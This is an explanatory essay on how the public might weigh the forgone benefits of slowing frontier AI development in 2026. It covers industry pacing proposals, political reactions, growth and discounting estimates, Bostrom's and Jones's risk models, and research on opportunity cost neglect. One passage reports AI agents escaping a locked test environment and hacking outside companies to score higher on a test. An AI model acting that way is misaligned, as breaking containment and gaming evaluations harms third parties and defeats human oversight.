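# How the public would see the costs of slowing AI development

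## What a slowdown would delay and who would pay

During 2026, several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems asked governments to help them build more slowly. They want time to learn how to control those systems and to prepare society for their misuse. If advanced AI would bring new medicines or faster growth in incomes, slowing its development would delay those benefits too. Voters would have to live with the delay, but they might well not notice it.

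A *slowdown* is any policy or agreement that makes the most capable AI systems arrive later. It can be mild, such as a rule that companies must test a model before releasing it, or severe. A *pause* is a severe slowdown that temporarily stops the training of more capable models. Training is the long and expensive computation that produces a model. People could keep using existing models during a pause.

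The *opportunity cost* of a choice is the value of the alternative someone gives up by making it. Suppose a nurse buys $60 of paint and spends a free Saturday painting the kitchen, passing up an extra shift that would have paid $300. The $300 is as much a cost of the painted kitchen as the paint is, and a bigger one, but only the paint comes with a receipt. If the nurse never looked at the list of open shifts, they may never think of the lost pay.

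### Three kinds of cost

People who talk about the cost of slowing AI may be thinking of a delayed cure or a fall in the value of a pension. Others may be thinking of the cost of AI itself, such as an electricity bill that they may hope a slowdown would lower. People tend to conflate these costs in debate, though they fall on different people at different times.

A *forgone benefit* is a gain that people miss, or get later, because of a slowdown. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. He also believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. If he is right, a slowdown of a year or two would leave some other families in the position his was in. Those who lose out would mostly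 be people who are not yet ill and workers whose pay has not yet risen. Their losses would come years from now, and hardly any of them could trace those losses to the policy. Amodei can identify his loss because the cure did arrive and he could compare the dates. During a slowdown, a family would have no cure to compare with, and even after one arrived, they would need to know that a different law would have brought it sooner.

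The benefits lost to a slowdown also depend on what it still allows. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends letting people keep running existing systems, partly because this lowers the cost of restraint. People would then lose only the benefits that later models would have added. In a private forecast, *financial costs of an ai pause* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects robotics to have roughly the same growing effect on the economy with or without a pause, reasoning that AI already has nearly enough general intelligence for robotics.

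An *immediate loss* reduces or takes away something people already have, such as savings or a job. Shareholders in AI companies and chipmakers would bear it, as would people whose pension funds hold those shares and workers who build and equip data centers. It could come within days, or even before a policy takes effect, since share prices respond to announcements. People could easily trace it to the slowdown because they would hear about both at the same time.

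Some of the visible effects would benefit people. Bayesian Investor predicts interest rates of roughly 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% with no AI regulation. The lower rate would help families taking out mortgages but hurt savers. These figures depend on the bold assumption that growth would climb to 30% a year by 2040 without a pause, so they are more useful as an illustration of who would gain and lose than as a forecast.

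A *build-out burden* is a harm people experience because companies are building and using AI now. Americans in both parties worry about lost farmland, strained water supplies and rising electricity bills as data centers spread to small towns, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Affected households already live with these problems and can see the data centers they blame. Losing a job to AI is also a build-out burden, though a laid-off worker may find it harder to establish the cause.

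Unlike the other two kinds, build-out burdens count in favor of a slowdown, but a slowdown would not necessarily relieve them. A rule about how companies use their newest models in research would leave existing data centers running and probably leave electricity bills unchanged. A ban on new data centers might help with the bills, but it would cause an immediate loss for the people who were going to build the centers. Voters who support "slowing AI" because of their electricity bills may therefore be supporting a policy that would not affect those bills.

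### The proposals of 2026

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked testing environment. They had reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI paused its model training and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development".

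A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The industry uses "frontier" to mean the most capable models at any given time. The letter's website lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; Willison (2026) quoted a count of 1,324 a few days after publication. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI itself carries out. They argue that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. The benefits of AI would be delayed only if someone used these tools to slow development.

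Amodei's essay of September 12 asked for an actual change of speed. He gave two reasons. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The OpenAI incident was the other. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents, if more capable, could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan had three steps:

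1. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, China above all.

Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His case and the case against him share a difficulty, because the public can see neither the disasters a slowdown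 prevents nor the cures it postpones.

The White House responded on September 29 with a voluntary accord. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest, but none of these promises sets a pace for AI development.

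On November 30 Amodei published an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes two further measures that would directly affect timing. A company with a much more capable model would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Regulators could also block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds. On the same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before each further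 step.

If a company produced one much stronger model a year, and the wait of 60 to 90 days held up all its work on the successor, each round of progress would take two to three months longer. That overstates the delay, since human researchers and older models would keep working in the meantime. A block under the thresholds would last until safety work caught up, and nobody can say how long that would take, so the benefits lost under the November plan could be slight or very large.

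Anthropic has already tried a small slowdown. According to Diario TI, it postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Probably few people outside the industry, if any, could say what they lost because of the delay.

### First reactions

The September essay won quick support from Amodei's competitors. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* quotes Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as writing "Dario is right" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", with details still to settle. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated agreement. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Musk nor Altman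 endorsed the whole plan.

President Trump disagreed. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, and he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China. He called the companies' warnings "a hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them, The Straits Times reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. House Speaker Mike Johnson also warned of losing "the race to China" in an interview covered by WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). But within the administration, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett called Amodei's steps "actually pretty sensible," according to The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*.

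David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, had a different complaint. In a September post, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves. He argued that they led the field and that the threat of lawsuits over dangerous products gave them enough reason to do it. Demanding new rules first looked to him like regulatory capture, in which established firms shape regulation to keep rivals out. He repeated the charge against the November plan, saying that big labs can absorb fixed costs that makers of small custom models cannot. Amodei's outline would apply only to frontier companies, which weakens that objection but doesn't eliminate it, because legislators would decide which companies count as frontier.

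Beijing objected to the demands Amodei paired with his call for cooperation. He wanted Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and crack down on smuggling. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

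These objections have little to do with delayed cures or lower future incomes. Trump said that AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot", but he stressed the risk of losing to a rival. Sacks talked about competitors, and Beijing talked about containment. The forgone benefits came up mainly among people close to the industry. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, warned that fear of self-improving AI was leading to policies that ban progress in fields like biomedicine and ignore tradeoffs in economic growth.

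Amodei lists AI's "great benefits" among his reasons for thinking a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His other reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that he believes AI can be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wished Amodei would say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. His answer would show how much weight he gives the benefits when competition with China is not a concern.

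### What the public might notice

Politicians may be silent about forgone benefits because of how they expect voters to react. One hypothesis is that the public barely notices forgone gains, even of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, until a transformative benefit arrives, meaning one large enough to change ordinary lives, such as a cure for a major disease. Until then, people's support for a slowdown would depend on the burdens and losses they can see. A higher electricity bill or a shrunken retirement account would matter more to them than a much larger gain that never arrives.

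This could be true because people don't think of the forgone gain, like the nurse who never looked at the list of shifts. Or they may think of it and reasonably find it small. A gain of $1 billion spread over some 340 million Americans is about $3 each, and it may never materialize.

The rival view is that people already value what AI promises and would resent a delay. A patient with an incurable illness, for example, may want a drug that doesn't exist yet. *The Closing Window* gives this view some support. It predicts that AI companies could win public backing by claiming benefits for future systems, even if those benefits have yet to appear, though job losses and misuse might cancel that backing out.

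If the hypothesis is right, telling people that a slowdown would cost the economy billions should barely reduce their support for it, while telling them that it would cut their own savings should reduce their support considerably. If the rival view is right, mentioning delayed cures alone should be enough to turn a sizable number of people against a slowdown.

People who hold either view expect public opinion to change. *The Closing Window* predicts that the most noticeable costs of a slowdown will grow as AI becomes part of the economy and daily life. For example, once a treatment discovered by AI is saving people with one disease, people still waiting for a treatment for another will be able to compare their situation with that success.

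## How large the forgone benefits could be

Nobody can observe the benefits lost to a slowdown, so every figure for them is calculated. Estimates range from a few billion dollars a year to more lives than humanity has lived so far. Much of the difference comes from how much each author expects of AI and how far into the future they count.

### What 90 days would cost

Suppose advanced AI will raise annual US economic growth from 2% to 3%, but a slowdown delays that increase by 90 days, the upper end of the initial wait in Amodei's November plan. The economy misses 90/365 of a year's extra growth, or about 0.25% of output. After that it grows as fast as it would have without the delay, so output stays about 0.25% lower every year.

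US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, is about $30 trillion. A loss of 0.25% is therefore $75 billion a year, an average of about $560 for each of roughly 133 million households. If AI adds only 0.1 percentage point to growth, the same delay costs $7.5 billion a year, or about $56 per household.

Some people expect AI to add far more than 1 percentage point to annual growth. The essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* cites simple growth models in which AI that can substitute for human labor raises growth rates at least tenfold. A tenfold rise from 2% to 20% a year would add 18 points.

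| AI adds to yearly growth | Output stays lower by | Loss per year | Loss per household per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 point | 0.025% | $7.5 billion | $56 |
| 1 point | 0.25% | $75 billion | $560 |
| 18 points | 4.4% | $1.3 trillion | $10,000 |

More precise figures for the economy would hardly change these results. Matt Clancy's *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* uses a GDP of about $90,000 per person and a population of 340 million, for a total of $30.6 trillion. In the 1-point case, each further trillion dollars of GDP adds $2.5 billion to the yearly loss, or $19 per household. The guess about AI's contribution matters far more, since varying it changes the result by a factor of more than 100.

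The most questionable assumption is that the economy never makes up the lost ground. That would be true if AI kept raising growth forever. But suppose AI adds 1 percentage point a year to growth for only ten years, while businesses learn to use it, and growth then returns to 2%. A 90-day delay would make that decade start and end 90 days later. In its last 90 days, the delayed economy would still be growing at 3% while the undelayed one grew at 2%, which would close the gap. The loss would be $75 billion a year for about a decade.

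The economy could also catch up sooner. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that the first models trained afterward would be much better than the last ones before it. If this closed the gap steadily over two years, the total loss would be about $75 billion, or $560 per household once instead of every year. In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists such a rebound among the ways a pause could go wrong, because explosive progress after a pause might be more dangerous than steady progress would have been.

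The example also assumes that the slowdown delays everything AI would contribute. If existing models can deliver half of the extra growth, the loss halves. The $560 figure is also an average, and a household that owns no shares might lose much less than one that owns many, because some of the extra output would go to shareholders as profit.

Even in the 1-point case, the loss from a 90-day delay would be too small to find in the national accounts. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is growth of about 0.5% in the second quarter and 1.1% in the third, a difference about twice the size of that loss.

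### How $30 billion a year becomes $1 trillion

A small yearly loss becomes very large when added up over many years. Advocates of faster growth sometimes claim that a single year of growth at 2.1% instead of 2% would be worth about $1 trillion to the United States. The extra 0.1% is $30 billion in the first year. Later growth builds on that higher level, so the gain lasts and grows with the economy.

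To add up gains from different years, economists discount the later ones, meaning that they count a future dollar as less than a dollar today. The Columbia Center on Poverty and Social Policy's *Benefit-Cost Analysis* gives the usual reason: someone can invest a dollar today and have more than a dollar next year. For a gain that grows at a steady rate forever, the total has a simple formula:

value today = first year's gain ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

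With a discount rate of 5% and growth of 2%, the present value is $30 billion ÷ (0.05 − 0.02), or $1 trillion. The formula works because a $1 trillion fund earning 5% could make these payments. In the first year it would earn $50 billion, pay out $30 billion and keep $20 billion. The fund would then be 2% bigger, so the next year's payment could be too.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. At a discount rate of 7% the same gain is worth $600 billion, and at 3% it is worth $3 trillion. If growth matches or exceeds the discount rate, the sum has no limit. This makes it hard to estimate the cost of delaying explosive growth, although interest rates would probably rise along with growth and keep the total finite.

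Clancy's article reaches a similar total with a different method. He multiplies $90 per person by 340 million Americans and by the 25 years that an average American, aged about 40, has left to work. This gives $765 billion, without discounting future years or counting people not yet born. He then adds the value of longer lives. US life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years per year for decades, and he assumes that 5% faster progress would raise that year's gain by 5%, or 1.8 days per person. At $282,000 for a year of life, the low end of the US health department's range, those days are worth $479 billion. The two parts add up to about $1.2 trillion.

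The article and the formula agree partly by luck. The formula counts income forever and leaves out health, while Clancy's rough sum counts income for 25 years and gets almost 40% of its total from health. If a year of life is valued at $1.5 million, the top of the department's range, the health part alone would be about $2.6 trillion.

Clancy also built a fuller model that discounts properly and includes future generations. His employer, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, describes it in *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026). The model projects the economy over 300 years, with and without the faster growth, and calculates the cash payment today that would make people as well off without the faster growth as with it. On the default settings, that payment is again $1.2 trillion.

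The same formula converts the $75 billion a year lost from the 90-day delay into $2.5 trillion, or nearly $19,000 per household. An opponent of a slowdown could honestly say that 90 days would cost the country $2.5 trillion, and a supporter could just as honestly describe the same loss as lowering output by a quarter of one percent.

Longer delays and bolder assumptions push the total higher. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers a burst of progress that leaves everything a year ahead of where it would have been. A slowdown that put everything a year behind would cost 2% of GDP at today's growth rate, which the paper's formula values at $20 trillion. An AI slowdown could do that only if AI drove nearly all progress. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* predicts that it eventually will, and compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. But if AI's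 share of growth is still small when the slowdown happens, most progress would continue anyway.

The discount rate also determines how much distant benefits count. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used a rate of 0.2% a year when it estimated how much research spending improves people's welfare. At that rate, a benefit 50 years away keeps about 90% of its value, compared with about 9% at a rate of 5%.

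### Counting lives

Dollar figures understate the loss for people who care mainly about cures. In the 2023 essay *The Costs of Caution*, the journalist Kelsey Piper argued that fears and hopes about AI both rest on the belief that machines may eventually do everything human researchers can. If they do, cures that would otherwise take generations might arrive within years, and people would die waiting for them if AI were delayed. Piper wanted supporters of caution to acknowledge this loss.

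The largest estimate comes from *Astronomical Waste*, in which Bostrom (2003) imagined a civilization that had spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed 10 trillion stars with 10 billion people living around each. Every second of delay in reaching that state would forfeit more than 10 trillion potential lives. Counting simulated minds raised the loss to about 10^29 lives per second. At the lower rate, a 90-day delay would forfeit nearly 80 billion billion potential lives.

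Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction should take priority over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would forfeit only a small fraction of the time that extinction would. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reckoning, a 90-day delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about one chance in 4 billion. Anyone who accepts his enormous estimate of what delay forfeits therefore has an even stronger reason to accept delays that make AI safer.

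The argument depends on giving full weight to the lives of people who might never exist. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about people who already exist, or will exist anyway, has more reason to want speed, since people alive today will die if the technology comes too late for them. His 2026 paper explores that view by considering only people now alive.

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 15 million in 90 days. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation when refusing it is also dangerous. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. With superintelligence, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, so they have about 1,400 years left on average. If launching superintelligence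 has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The highest acceptable risk of 97% depends almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence would give people 1,400 years of life. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. Both figures also assume that the only alternative is never to build superintelligence.

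A slowdown offers another alternative, which is to build it later and more safely. Bostrom's next model weighs the people who die during the wait against the fall in risk that the wait buys. The best waiting time depends on how risky a launch would be today and how quickly safety research reduces that risk. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with no discounting of future years:

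| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years |

Each yearly fall is a proportion of the current risk, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk down to 18%. The longest waits make sense when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate, because waiting is pointless if research barely reduces it and a long wait is unnecessary if research reduces it very fast.

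In the model, if people have 40 years left to live on average, about 0.6% of them would die during a 90-day delay. If the risk today were 20%, the delay would have to lower it by about half a percentage point, or one chance in 200, to make up for those deaths. That reduction is much larger than one chance in 4 billion, but safety researchers might still achieve it.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the centuries of extra life count for less and longer waits make sense. With a 50% risk that research can't reduce, the advice switches from launching at once to never launching. Bostrom also tried a version in which safety research speeds up once the finished system exists, because researchers can then study it. In many cases the best plan was to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. Amodei's proposed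 wait follows a similar logic, since it would begin only once a company had a much more capable model.

People would also disagree about timing for selfish reasons. Someone who is old or gravely ill may not survive a delay and has little to lose from a gamble, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for better odds.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom does say that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but he deliberately leaves out future generations and says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

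The paper is weaker on ordinary medicine. Bostrom grants that it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without superintelligence. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. The more ordinary medicine or existing AI can do, the less people lose by waiting.

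### What extra income is worth

Bostrom's results come mostly from longer lives. Economists have asked how much risk people should accept if AI mainly makes them richer. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), AI raises the growth of consumption (what people spend on goods and services) to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries some chance of human extinction.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from how Americans value their own safety. Their choices suggest that a year of life is worth about $250,000, while average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Society should keep using the AI as long as

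yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

At a risk of 1% a year, the left side is 1% × 6, or 6%, which is less than 10%, so the growth is worth the risk. At 2% it is 12%, which is more than 10%, so society should stop at once. Jones made up both risks for illustration, and nobody knows the real one well enough to say whether the growth is worth it.

If running the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, how long society should run it depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, which economists call logarithmic utility, society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Many economists think money loses its value faster than that. With a risk aversion of 2, another standard assumption, well-being can't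 rise above a certain ceiling, however high incomes go. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total extinction risk of 4%.

Jones also calculates how large a one-time extinction risk AI's benefits would justify. With a risk aversion of 2, an AI that brought 10% growth would justify a risk of up to 4.9%. An AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would justify only 7.1%, because people would already be near the limit of what money can add to their well-being. But if the AI that brought 10% growth also halved death rates, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does.

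By Jones's figures, a permanent 0.25% cut in consumption is about as bad as a 0.04% chance of extinction if a year of life is worth six years of consumption. The 90-day delay in the 1-point example would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about one chance in 2,400. Jones doesn't model a delay himself, though he notes that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered.

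Medicine is the most important part of the case against a slowdown. If AI would mainly raise incomes in a country that is already rich, the loss from a short delay is small compared with the benefit of even a small improvement in safety. Poorer people would lose more, since extra income does more for them, and Jones finds that they would accept greater risks. But if AI would greatly extend lives, everyone would lose a lot from a delay.

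### From a discovery to a treatment

Fifteen million deaths in 90 days is an upper limit, because AI would have to prevent every death from the day it arrived, and medicine moves much more slowly than that. Bostrom himself expects AI that falls just short of human-level generality to reduce deaths slowly at first, because new treatments have to pass long trials and then reach patients around the world.

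Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how long this can take. The disease scars the lungs until patients can no longer breathe properly, and half of them die within three to four years. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't stop it. Insilico Medicine, which is developing the drug, used AI to identify a protein, TNIK, that nobody had linked to this kind of scarring, and to design a molecule that blocks it (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

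By February 2023, the drug was far enough along for US regulators to grant it orphan status, which gives companies incentives to treat rare diseases. In 2025, the company published results from a 12-week trial that showed promising effects on lung function. On September 9, 2026, it announced the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. The trial will give 320 patients in China the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Its lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase 3 "under favorable conditions". The drug could also fail, as many do at this stage.

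If all goes well, patients will get rentosertib in 2029 or 2030, at least six years after it received orphan status. About half of the patients diagnosed when Phase 3 began will have died by then. A slowdown that began today wouldn't affect them, because the drug already exists and faster AI models can't shorten 52 weeks of treatment.

The patients who would lose out are those who need drugs that nobody has discovered yet. If a pause in training new models postponed a discovery by 90 days and the trials took as long as ever, the treatment would arrive 90 days late, perhaps in the mid-2030s. The delay might be shorter if companies already had more promising molecules than they could test, because hospitals and trial budgets would then limit new treatments more than a shortage of ideas. Insilico alone picked nine new candidates for development in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

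## Why forgone benefits may carry little weight

A delayed cure or a pay rise that never comes can be a large loss and still count for little when people decide whether to support a slowdown. They may not think of the benefit at all. If they do, they may doubt that AI would have delivered it, expect it to go to other people, or see nobody to blame for its absence. Researchers have tested some of these reactions, but most of the experiments were about other subjects, such as choosing stereos or deciding about vaccines, so applying the results to an AI slowdown takes some guesswork.

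### An invented household

Consider a school secretary and a delivery driver who live together. Suppose a slowdown would leave the average household $1,000 a year poorer than it would otherwise have been. The couple might reason as follows (every number is invented):

| What the couple think | What the forgone benefit is worth to them |
|---|---|
| AI would bring the average household an extra $1,000 a year | $1,000 |
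| There is only a 40% chance of that | $400 |
| Our share would be a quarter of the average | $100 |
| Missing a gain is half as bad as losing money we already have | $50 |

A new bank fee of $60 a year would bother people more than a forgone benefit of the same size. If they never think of the forgone benefit, they give it no weight, however large it is.

Some of this shrinkage is reasonable. If the couple have judged the odds and their share correctly, they stand to lose only $100 on average. Overlooking the benefit altogether would be a mistake. It is less clear whether they should halve it because nobody took anything from them, and people disagree about this.

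### Thinking of the benefit at all

*Opportunity cost neglect* is the tendency to judge a choice without thinking of what it rules out. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (2009), Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues asked 150 students to imagine that a film they wanted was on sale on DVD for $14.99. Some students could choose between buying it and "not buy", and 75% would have bought it. For the others, the second option was keeping the $14.99 for other purchases, and only 55% would have bought it. Anyone who doesn't buy the DVD keeps the money, so the second wording added no information and should have made no difference to students who had already thought of other uses for the money.

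The researchers found a similar effect with real money. They gave 88 students $10 each and let them buy either a $10 insulated mug or a $3.99 ceramic one. Mentioning that the ceramic mug would leave them with $6.01 raised the share who chose it from 40% to 60%, though with so few students the result was only borderline significant.

Thinking harder about the choice didn't seem to help much. In another experiment, 235 students chose between two stereos, and the researchers asked some of them to list the pros and cons first. Among these students, only 13% mentioned anything else they could buy with the price difference. When the description of the cheaper stereo pointed out that it would leave them with $300, 30% did.

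A reminder of forgone benefits can also work without mentioning the choice. When students listed things they would like to buy for about $20, supposedly for a separate study, the share who then chose the cheaper of two phones rose from 30% to 47%. If the same is true of AI, news of a cure might remind people what a slowdown could delay, even if the story doesn't mention a slowdown.

Later researchers have replicated the effect, but it is much smaller than it first appeared. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) combined 39 experiments with about 12,000 participants. The average difference between groups was 0.22 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium. The 2009 experiments had found effects of 0.45 to 0.85, and without them the average fell to 0.16. An effect of 0.16 would turn an even split between two options into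 roughly 57% to 43%.

The evidence on public policy is thinner. In *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, Persson and Tinghög (2020) asked 957 people to act as policymakers and decide whether to fund a health program. The participants were members of the Swedish public and international experts on setting priorities in health care. Reminding them that the money could go to other programs made them 6 to 10 percentage points less likely to fund it.

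Maguire and colleagues expected more neglect in policy decisions than in shopping, because policy decision-makers aren't spending their own money. The average effect was smaller for policy, though the difference could easily be due to chance. One study of health care rationing found no effect, while a study of criminal punishment found quite a large one when participants learned what a sentence would cost.

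The law review article *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* applies the idea to voters and argues that neglect leads them to demand policies they would otherwise oppose, including regulation. That may be true of a slowdown, but a reminder of AI's benefits might persuade fewer people than the reminders in the experiments did. A student who keeps $14.99 is certain to have it to spend, while a voter who rejects a slowdown gets only a chance of a benefit from AI.

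However, Maguire and colleagues cite an argument by Weiss and Kivetz that people may overestimate what they are missing when an outside constraint limits their choice, because they experience the missing option as a loss. A government pause would be such a constraint, so telling people that they can't have the next AI model might make them want it more.

Cures may also come to mind more easily than other forgone benefits. In late 2025, Anthropic asked 51,993 Americans about their three biggest hopes for AI. The most common choice was curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's, at 48%, compared with 23% for technological progress, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. But the survey asked people directly about their hopes, and someone who hopes AI will cure cancer may not think of that when a pollster asks whether companies should slow down.

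### Noticing how large it is

Even people who think of the forgone benefit may give little weight to its size. *Scope insensitivity* is the tendency to value a large quantity little more than a small one. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Different groups heard that covering the ponds with nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. On average they offered $80, $78 and $88, so the group told about 100 times as many birds offered only 10% more.

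Exxon funded the study after its 1989 tanker spill in Alaska, during a dispute over whether courts should rely on such surveys to set damages for oil spills. The economist Michael Hanemann, who defended the surveys, pointed out that the questionnaire also described the birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% or about 2% of the population. Shoppers who paid attention to the percentages could reasonably have seen three small problems of similar importance. Richard Carson, another defender, found in a 1997 review of the wider literature that people in most surveys would pay significantly more for a larger quantity. But the amount they would pay often rises much less than the quantity does, so the bird study exaggerates a real tendency.

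If people react this way to AI, they may treat a loss of $7.5 billion a year much like one of $75 billion, because few people ever deal with sums that large. Per household, the same losses are about $56 and $560 a year, a difference most people would notice. The invented couple could therefore underestimate a national loss and still judge their own quite accurately.

### Believing in it

People can't feel the loss of a benefit they don't expect. In August 2026, *The AI expectations gap*, by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, found that 91% of responding Anthropic staff, but only 39% of US adults, thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The study surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. A further survey of 7,613 adults in September put the public figure at 44%.

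Anthropic staff and the public mostly agreed about current AI. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group thought it could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten staff expected AI to be doing research by itself by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public, but hardly any staff, said AI would never be able to do it.

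Anthropic's staff know the technology well, but they work for a company whose value depends on high expectations, so their answers don't show that the public is wrong. Someone who doubts that AI will make great discoveries is being consistent when they don't count those discoveries as a loss from a slowdown. Reminding them of the loss wouldn't change their view of a slowdown unless it also changed what they expect from AI.

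Using AI may lead people to expect more of it. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to be able to do at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it. The survey can't show whether using AI raises expectations or people who already expect more of AI are more likely to use it.

A discovery also doesn't bring benefits right away, since a new drug still has to pass years of trials. Futurism's *Ordinary People Fear AI*, reporting on a study by Stanford University's AI center, says that 44% of US adults expect AI to have a positive impact on medical care, compared with 84% of experts. For the economy, the figures are 21% and 69%. Because the public is more hopeful about medical care than the economy, opponents of a slowdown may find it easier to talk about delayed cures than lost growth.

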